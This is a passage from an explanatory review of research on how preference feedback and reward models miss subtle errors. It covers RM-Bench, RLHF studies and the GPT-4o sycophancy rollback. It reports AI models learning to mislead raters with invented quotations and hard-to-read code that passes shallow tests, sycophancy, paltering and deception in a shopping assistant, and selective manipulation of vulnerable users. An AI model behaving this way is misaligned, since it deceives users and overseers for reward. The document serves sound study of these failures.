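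Raters don't always have a settled opinion, so some disagreement may reflect neither error nor taste. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to AI models and score the replies. They found 683 cases of one person scoring two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

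In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the exchanges were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 57% of these concerned content that gave people no real basis for a preference, such as a greeting. Another 32% involved a reply that people could reasonably view in different ways, such as a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model. Only 9% looked like failures to read or understand the task. In one of those, the AI only repeated the user's words, and the same person scored the reply 47 once and 1 another time, so a rater can evidently miss an obvious error on one occasion and catch it on another.

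Inconsistent raters can also push the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, one person scored a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The new verdicts may still be wrong, because a consistent rater may be consistently too strict. Most of these judgements also concerned values, where opinions are harder to determine than facts. The SciArena researchers were much more consistent, repeating their earlier choice 94% of the time after at least two weeks.

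Auditors can identify rater mistakes most confidently on questions with a definite answer. If someone prefers 3.16 to 3 as the square root of 9, the cause could be haste or a misclick, but not taste. For other choices, an auditor could show the original rater the error and ask them to choose again. A rater who switches had probably missed the error, while one who keeps the same choice either gave it little weight or valued something else more. None of these audits asked the original raters to choose again.

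## What reward models trained on preferences penalise

Raters' choices reach the language model through a reward model, which may penalise an error more or less than the raters did. To measure the penalty, researchers take an answer, change one property while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and have the reward model score both versions:

$$\text{effect of the change} = r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{original}}$$

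A negative effect on the score is a penalty. Scoring takes little compute, so researchers can repeat the test on thousands of pairs. The two versions in each pair also differ in far fewer ways than two answers in a stored comparison.

### Changing one property at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) varied five properties of responses: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. One jargon-filled version replaces the statement that exercise keeps blood pressure healthy with the statement that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". A vague version replaces a specific claim about exercise and body fat with several broad ones, such as that exercise "supports health".

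A language model made these changes. Because rewriting can leave traces of its own, the researchers had the model rewrite each altered answer again to remove the property, then compared the two rewrites. They tested three AI judges and four reward models, all four trained on a public preference dataset from the company Skywork. For each property, people compared 100 pairs, with three votes on each pair.

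The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at about 15%, because people and reward models both usually preferred lists. It exceeded 50%, worse than chance, for jargon and vagueness. Vagueness matters most for subtle errors because a vague claim is hard to prove false, so raters may penalise it less, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest. A model rewarded for vagueness can avoid checkable errors by making fewer claims that are specific enough to test.

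The 39.4% disagreement figure may be somewhat too high because people could declare a tie, which the formula counts as a vote against the altered version. A reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so some of the disagreement may come from pairs that people considered equal.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training comparisons to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one answer had a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, the correlation with being chosen was about the same in the training data as in the new human judgements. Across the altered pairs, having more of a property correlated on average at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with the reward models'. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify subtle patterns in their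 training data.

Part of this amplification comes from how the test counts preferences. If raters choose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives jargon a bonus of 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus would reproduce the raters' behaviour. But it would score the jargon version higher in every pair where nothing else differed, and the test records only which version scored higher, so a 54.4% preference among raters would show up as 100%. The small bonus can still do harm under strong optimisation.

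The AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models were closer to the human rate.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training comparisons in which neither answer had a given property and rewrote the rejected answer to add it. They then trained the models to prefer the original chosen answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the improvement in vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. In every new example, the rejected answer had the added property, so the training also discouraged properties that the models had not overvalued.

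Some attempts to remove a preference for length also overshot. *One Bias After Another* describes a test in which a language model padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, were less likely to rank a correct solution above a wrong one when the correct one was padded. All five reward models in the study also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt.

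### Small errors against differences in style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on errors of substance. One question asks about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and the faulty answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon. One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the faulty answer 4.47, and a longer version of the faulty answer 4.66.

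GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For 183 general questions, the researchers had it insert a factual error, and people checked the result. For mathematics and code, they used GPT-4o's own errors, which they found by comparing results with known answers and running tests. The safety questions paired a refusal with a harmful answer, or a useful answer with a needless refusal. Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type.

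The table gives the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score at 70.1%. Guessing would give 50%. The safety figures are calculated from the published averages.

| Fault in the worse answer | Better answer more elaborate | Same style | Worse answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content or needless refusal | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Planted factual error | 95% | 80% | 34% |
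| Wrong mathematical solution | 88% | 66% | 28% |
| Faulty program | 76% | 57% | 31% |

According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model that scores content should do well in all three columns, while one that relies on length or formatting should do well in the first and badly in the last. By that standard, this reward model scored safety on content and everything else largely on style.

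The factual errors were the same in every column, so the fall from 80% to 34% comes from the change in style. The reward model could usually recognise the better answer when the styles matched, but it gave the error less weight than the difference in style. In mathematics and code, it often failed to recognise the better answer even when the styles matched.

The last column is a severe test because short answers to the general questions averaged 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while formatted answers with a planted error averaged 489. A long answer with one false statement may tell the user much more that is true, so there can be reasons besides style to prefer it. The safety answers differed throughout, whereas a factual error might change one word. The table therefore shows that reward models penalise obvious faults more reliably, but not how much of this is due to the kind of fault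 and how much to the amount of text that changed.

Later reward models score higher. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports an overall accuracy of 82.6% for one of its models and 83.9% for RM-R1, a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The second version of the earlier Skywork model had scored 64.7%. The overall score is the average of the three style conditions, so a model that scored 82.6% overall and 90% in each of the two easier conditions would have scored about 68% in the hardest, where the best model of 2024 averaged 46.6%.

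Ordinary ratings alone don't explain the results of *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Its human labellers had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run code to verify it. AI models, guided by these labels, then judged far more comparisons than people did.

A reward model that is not swayed by style can still miss errors. In *RM-Bench*, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model trained directly on preferences, picked the correct answer to general questions 80% of the time even when the false one was more elaborate. But when both answers had the same style, it picked the correct mathematical solution only 52% of the time and the correct program 50% of the time. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a similar pattern in two process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Rewording barely changed their scores, but they did not reliably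 detect logical errors.

### Long answers and natural errors

An error may also be harder to catch in a long answer. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted false or harmful statements at different places in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They paired each answer with another that had a similar but true or harmless statement at the same place, so that a model could not identify the error just by noticing an awkward interruption. They made 7,200 such pairs and used them to test GPT-4o, acting as a judge, and a conventional reward model from Skywork.

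The conventional reward model was about as accurate on long answers as on short ones, but it caught more errors near the end of an answer than near the start. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to give more weight to the later part of a text, because the two texts in each training comparison began with the same request and differed only later. GPT-4o became less accurate as answers grew longer and did worst when the error was in the middle.

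Huang and colleagues describe these trends for both false and harmful statements and do not conclude that either kind is easier to catch. A comparison would be hard to interpret because GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit the surrounding text, while the harmful ones were stock phrases that probably stood out more.

Planted errors may also make reward models look better than they are. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models pick the one accurate answer out of four. Some of the wrong answers contained mistakes that a language model had made unprompted, and others came from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Reward models scored lowest when all three wrong answers contained unprompted mistakes. This may be because a model instructed to make an error writes something slightly unusual, which a reward model can detect without knowing the fact.

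For people, planted errors can be harder to find than naturally occurring ones, as they were for OpenAI's code reviewers, whose colleagues had tried to hide the bugs they planted. Whether planted errors are easier to find therefore depends on who plants them and who looks for them.

Even the natural errors in *RewardBench 2* are probably easier to catch than average. GPT-4o first judged which answers were accurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to agree on the best answer in each set of four. The researchers discarded about 30% of the questions because the two models disagreed, which likely removed errors that fooled either model.

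With those cautions, the Skywork reward model in the table above did worse on factual accuracy than on safety. It picked the accurate answer 69.9% of the time and the right answer to safety questions 93.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Its 2025 successor scored 84.6% and 96.7%, narrowing the gap from 23 percentage points to 12.

### Amplifying or correcting raters' mistakes

A reward model can both catch errors its raters missed and exaggerate their biases, because it can turn a slight tendency in their choices into a consistent ranking. In the earlier example, raters who notice a false statement one time in ten pick the true answer only 55% of the time. If the answers differ in no other way, a reward model fitted to those choices ranks the true answer first every time. A slight preference for jargon becomes consistent in the same way.

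The reward model can correct its raters like this only if it recognises the falsehood. It can recognise a list or a technical term in any subject, but it must have learned some physics to detect the error in saying that pasta cooks faster in Denver. Otherwise, it can't generalise from the few labels that penalise the error to other answers that contain it. The reward model is therefore more likely to amplify raters' preferences about style than their factual errors.

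*RM-Bench* shows how strongly the source of the preferences affects the result. It tests models trained from the same starting model on about 60,000 comparisons each, taken from different sources. The table shows how often each model picked the correct answer over one with a planted factual error. The first three columns of figures are for conventional reward models. The last is for language models trained directly on the same preferences, which score an answer by how much training raised its probability.

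| Source of the preferences | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Same style, direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, paid workers | 61% | 60% | 53% | 71% |
| Stack Exchange, users' votes | 89% | 67% | 20% | 73% |
| Nectar, rankings by an AI model | 75% | 48% | 16% | 64% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023, public votes | 88% | 54% | 13% | 76% |

The reward model trained on Arena votes did little better than chance when the answers matched in style, and it nearly always chose the more elaborate answer when they didn't. This supports the view that reward models learn a preference for style from voters. But the datasets differ in their answers as well as their raters. In Arena, stronger models probably wrote longer and better formatted answers, which would make style a useful clue to quality. The result for Nectar shows that having an AI model rank the answers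 does not remove the problem.

Direct training on the same Arena votes raised accuracy from 54% to 76% when the right and wrong answers matched in style, so the votes did not cause the reward model's low accuracy. *RM-Bench* attributes the improvement to comparing the trained model with its starting point, since accuracy fell without that comparison. But the directly trained model picked the correct answer only 22% of the time when the wrong one was more elaborate. It could usually detect the planted error, but its preference for elaborate answers outweighed the error.

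The clearest evidence that reward models use knowledge from outside the preference data comes from Malik and colleagues, who trained different starting models on the same preferences. With one set of comparisons, a reward model with 70 billion parameters picked the accurate answer 79.6% of the time, and one with 8 billion did so 74.3% of the time. On mathematics, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong in that subject, scored 71.6%, and one built on a Llama model of similar size scored 61.7%. These are the best results from several training runs and rest on only a few hundred questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

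The labels mattered at least as much. Replacing the first set of comparisons with Skywork's lowered the smaller model's factual accuracy from 74.3% to 62.9% and raised its safety score from 81.1% to 88.0%. GPT-4o labelled the first set, so although the experiment shows that reward models draw on their starting models, it doesn't show that they correct human raters. To show that, researchers would have to give the same subtle errors to a reward model and to the people whose choices trained it.

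Writing out its reasoning may help a model use the knowledge it already has. In the mathematics part of *Long-form RewardBench*, most conventional reward models picked the correct solution about 70% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can work through a problem before judging, reached 90.2%. Gemini is also probably a more capable model, so the written reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

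A reward model's knowledge helps most when it covers what the language model gets wrong, but developers have a reason to build both from the same model. Malik and colleagues started with a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks and trained it with RLHF. Good reward models built from that model or its later versions raised the average to about 60. Reward models built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised it only to about 55 or 56, although they had scored higher on the benchmark. But a reward model with the same origins as the language model probably has many of the same gaps in its knowledge. If the language model writes that pasta cooks faster at altitude, the reward model may fail to penalise the mistake.

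## Whether training on feedback makes errors harder to see

To find out how training affects errors that raters and reward models overlook, researchers measure the model's error rate and its false acceptance rate before and after training. The false acceptance rate is how often people judge the model's wrong answers to be correct.

### Reading questions and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

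People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These judges had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs.

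Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward imitated a hurried reviewer, since raters in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests per program.

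| | Reading, reward from verdicts | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in false acceptance as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases.

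The models' accuracy hardly changed, so most of the extra approval must have gone to wrong answers. For the Arena reward, the published figures show how much. Approved answers consist of the right and wrong answers that raters accepted. Mistaken verdicts consist of the wrong answers they accepted and the right ones they rejected. Adding the changes in these two totals and subtracting the change in accuracy, which was −1.8 points, gives twice the change in accepted wrong answers:

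$$\frac{9.4 + 7.4 - (-1.8)}{2} = 9.3$$

As a share of all answers, accepted wrong answers rose by 9.3 points. That is nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval.

Less effort by the raters does not explain the result, because they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Harder questions don't explain it either, because the researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming. Nine of the ten raters made more mistakes when judging the trained model's programs, but with so few people the result only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading experiment).

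Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for truly correct answers. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the increase in false acceptance.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, the reading model often gave poor arguments for wrong answers. Some switched from supporting one option to supporting the other, and some cited evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their faults were subtler, such as a mistaken claim about cause and effect. The model also quoted selectively from the passage and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The rater agreed with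 the answer, writing that the statistics "in the article" showed it was correct.

In programming, the trained model made fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first one. In one problem, the program had to determine whether stretches of a list of 1s and −1s could be rearranged to add up to zero. The original model put its faulty check in a short separate function, where the mistake was easy to find, but the trained model wrote nested loops that were hard to follow. The trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

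Training a model to pass easy tests explains why its programs passed them, but it explains less directly why the code became harder to read, because automatic tests don't measure readability. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters had to rely more on tests, which the programs were likely to pass.

The researchers also tried to detect misbehaviour from the model's internal activity, but their detector did little better than guessing. A similar method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Success on planted misbehaviour may therefore not carry over to errors that arise by accident. The result does not settle whether the model had any internal record of being wrong.

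### What the reading model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments and found serious problems in the reading task. During training, the code cut passages so short that most of them (about 86–88%, as judged by GPT-4o) lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model scored the argument without the passage, using only the question and the two possible answers.

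Under these conditions, the model could seldom learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not detect whether its answers were correct. Training could still reward arguments that sounded convincing. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. They also noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The version released as the starting point for training already chose B in 88.5% of cases, so both models mostly produced arguments for a fixed choice.

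The re-examination then repeated the experiment with the Arena reward, this time giving both the model and the reward model the full passage. It replaced Llama 2 7B, which could not take in such long texts, with Llama 3.1 8B, and required the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward now rose with it. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

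To separate the effect of the full passages from that of the other changes, Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the passage was important for learning the task. But it no longer fell as it had in the original experiment. The missing text therefore can't be the only cause of the original decline, although the re-examination says at one point that it is. The model or the prompts must also have contributed, but the researchers lacked the computing budget to test these separately.

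A model whose accuracy stays near chance could also become more persuasive. The re-examination would not have detected this, because it did not repeat the human study. It shows that a better set-up can make the model right more often, but not whether people find the remaining errors easier or harder to catch.

Even if the remaining errors became as convincing as in the original experiment, greater accuracy could still reduce the number that raters accept. If raters accept 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, a model that improves from 49% to 72% accuracy goes from about 24 accepted errors per hundred answers to about 20. If its accuracy stays at 50%, the number rises to about 35. The re-examination therefore removes much of the support for the claim that ordinary training makes people accept more errors overall, but it leaves open whether each remaining error is harder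 to spot.

### The reply and the programming result

The December 2025 version of the re-examination included a reply from Wen and colleagues, who wrote that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and earlier research on supervising AI had used similar limits. They said they had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or trained it on examples of deception. They also argued that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

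Their defence of the reward model is partly convincing. A rater who never opens the source judges an argument much as that reward model did, and the votes on citations in Search Arena suggest that many users never open it. But a hurried rater can still check a quotation or two, so withholding the whole passage from the reward model is an extreme version of the problem. Hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer is harder to defend. Developers normally want a model to read the document it is asked about, and a model that can read it has another way to earn reward besides sounding convincing.

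The reading experiment is best understood as a study of questions whose answers neither the model nor the reward model can find. On these questions, training made wrong arguments more convincing to people who did have the passage. Real models face similar questions when users ask about obscure facts or private events. The experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, and its 24-point rise is a poor estimate of the usual effect.

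The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. These limits may have encouraged dense code and guesses about missing requirements, which could explain part of the loss of readability. But most descriptions were complete, and a program that satisfied the whole description would normally have earned the reward. The critics, who did not rerun this experiment, wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

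The programming experiment therefore remains fairly good evidence that optimising for a shallow check can produce errors that pass similar checks by people. It is evidence about human preference feedback only so far as the reward's two easy tests resemble human judgement. The resemblance was reasonable for these raters, since the reward's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different raters' verdicts. The correlation between their verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49. A full set of tests would be harder to pass, whether a rater ran it or the reward was based on it.

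### Agreeing with a mistaken user

An answer can also mislead without an elaborate argument, by confirming what the user already believes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this tendency in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. To look for its source in human feedback, they had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF for 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors that raters would choose an answer. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

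For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers then compared a false answer that supported the user with a true answer that corrected the user. They scored the answers with the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which had learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences.

The reward model preferred the false answer 95% of the time when the correction was a single sentence such as "I don't think that's right." Such a correction explains nothing, so this figure is a poor measure of how much the model rewards truth. When the true answer explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but it still preferred the false answer 45% of the time for the hardest group of misconceptions.

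For each pair, five crowdworkers without internet access compared the false answer with the explained correction. They also tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Because they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, they had no personal reason to want agreement, so their errors look more like failures to notice falsehoods than a preference for flattery.

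The test was severe because the researchers picked each false answer from 4,096 attempts, using another reward model to find the most appealing one. Some of the "correct" answers are also debatable. The hardest group includes the claims that a particular diet programme is "sensible" and that learning languages improves critical thinking, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. The 45% figure thus comes from carefully selected falsehoods on a small and imperfect list, and it gives no reason to expect the same rate in ordinary conversation.

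The effect of optimisation depended on the method and on the kind of sycophancy. The researchers measured three kinds: praising work because the user likes it, changing a factual answer to suit the user, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When they generated up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the model changed fewer factual answers and repeated fewer mistakes about poems. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, however, biased praise and repeated mistakes both increased. In another model, biased praise and changed answers increased, while repeated mistakes showed no clear trend. All three kinds were present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences are not the only source. Shapira and colleagues would also predict mixed results, since in their analysis optimisation increases agreement only where the reward favours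 it.

A further experiment shows that a reward model can reduce falsehoods and still leave many in place. The researchers told a model to agree with the user's misconception, generated 4,096 answers and used the reward model to choose among them. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth, choosing from the same answers, would have left about 25%. The reward model therefore selected a truthful answer for only about a third of the misconceptions where one was available.

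This failure arose partly because the reward model gave too little weight to some falsehoods that it could evidently detect. When the researchers added a short exchange at the start, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, the same model chose truthful answers more often.

### When agreement is appropriate

Agreeing with the user is only a fault when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore re-examined human preferences using an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a dataset of judgements by people in five countries.

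| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, raters favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Much of the apparent preference for matching the user's beliefs may therefore be a preference for correct answers. But Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. A liking for being agreed with doesn't explain all of these preferences, but it seems to explain how some people judge some kinds of claim.

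A reward model could learn to reward agreement itself, even when the agreement in its training data is justified. If most users in the data are right, agreement and accuracy usually occur together, and a reward model that can't check the users' claims may not distinguish the two. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this possibility but did not train a model on the preference data to test it.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge with written rubrics. Each rubric either emphasised or discouraged a value such as supportiveness. The researchers deliberately chose 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy. One rubric, for social harmony, rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

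After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. The difference grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 3.0 at the end, and was in the same direction for all 20 values. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

Optimisation can therefore amplify a preference for agreement, but the effect here was small, even though some rubrics explicitly rewarded agreement. Longer training or a looser constraint might increase it. A separate test of 14 models found a larger effect without further training: placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points.

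### Claims the rater cannot check

Training had a much larger effect in an experiment where users could not check what the assistant told them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an AI shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit*, a title that uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer could see only the price. The customer asked for a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and the researchers varied the information the assistant had about it.

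*RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by much the same group, had trained the models to satisfy users during the conversation, before the users knew how their purchases had turned out. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the requested feature.

| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
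| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant recommended the cheapest product largely regardless of whether it had the feature. The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. Its claims matched these estimates much less closely than before training. They conclude that the model had become less inclined to report the facts, rather than confused about them. In the reading experiment, by contrast, the model usually had no way to find out the answer.

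The training also increased paltering, the researchers' term for statements that are literally true but misleading. For example, an assistant might mention an investment fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. Such an omission is harder to catch than a false statement because checking each sentence won't reveal it. In the shopping test, paltering rose by 57.8 points and unsupported claims by 55.6 points.

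Paltering also did more harm after training. The researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value customers got from their decisions. The loss associated with paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed about the same. Vague qualifiers such as "may help" did a little harm before training and no measurable harm afterwards. Paltering was therefore the most damaging kind of misleading language in the trained model, and it contains no false statement for a rater to find.

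These results depend heavily on the set-up. A customer who can see only the price cannot detect a false claim before rating the conversation, so the detection rate is zero by design. *RLHS* allows feedback to come from either people or a language model standing in for them, so the increases should not be read as a measure of how real shoppers would shape a model. The same kinds of misleading language increased by only about 8–10 points on a broader test of 100 assistant roles, and by 4–10 points on political questions.

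The measurements of misleading language are also less certain than those of false claims about products. Whether a product has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but people often disagree about whether a true statement misleads. An AI judge identified paltering and the other forms of misleading language. When people did the same task, their agreement with each other was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched their majority opinion 70–90% of the time.

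### Why feedback from users is different

Chandna and colleagues stress that a shopper who rates an assistant is in a different position from a paid rater. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people and that deployed systems have already done so, but they attribute those cases to feedback from users. The best-known example is the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

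A developer can tell paid raters to check facts, give them time and sources, and compare their verdicts with an expert's. Users who press a thumbs-up button usually have no instructions, and they may be rating how the conversation made them feel. They may also hold the mistaken belief that the answer should correct. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues expected their crowdworkers to be more reliable than users.

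Users may learn later that a product lacked a promised feature or that a program crashed, while a paid rater moves on to the next pair of answers. This advantage helps only if the developer collects feedback after the user has found out, because a rating given at the end of a conversation records satisfaction with what the assistant promised.

Many datasets fall between these two types. The workers who produced HH-RLHF chose answers as if they had written the requests for themselves. Arena voters ask their own questions, but they also see a second answer, which may help them notice a false claim in the first. Users who give a thumbs-up to a single answer have no second answer to compare it with.

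Training on user feedback can also teach a model which users it can manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive those users for higher ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

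This selective behaviour would be hard to find by sampling ordinary conversations. If a model misleads only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, has about a 36% chance of seeing none of the affected ones. Williams and colleagues also added safety training and used an AI judge to filter out harmful answers during training. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how many real people would reward manipulation.

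## Faults observed in deployed models

If feedback removes the faults people notice and leaves those they miss, released models should make few obvious mistakes, and a growing share of their remaining mistakes should be subtle. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies change many things between versions and publish little about how they train. One case is better known because OpenAI had to withdraw a model and explain why.

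### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

A shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, which made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The later account explains that OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, which cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial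 by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A moderate change in weights can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one. Suppose the flattering answer scores 0.4 lower on the primary signal and 0.6 higher on user feedback. If user feedback makes up 30% of the total reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.1 lower overall. At 50%, it scores 0.1 higher, even though its scores on the two signals are the same as before.

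OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, based partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of feedback had just become a training reward. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well in such a trial whether or not its answers are good for people, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward.

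The only warning came from expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the favourable numbers, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. The problem was clear after two days of wider use, and OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

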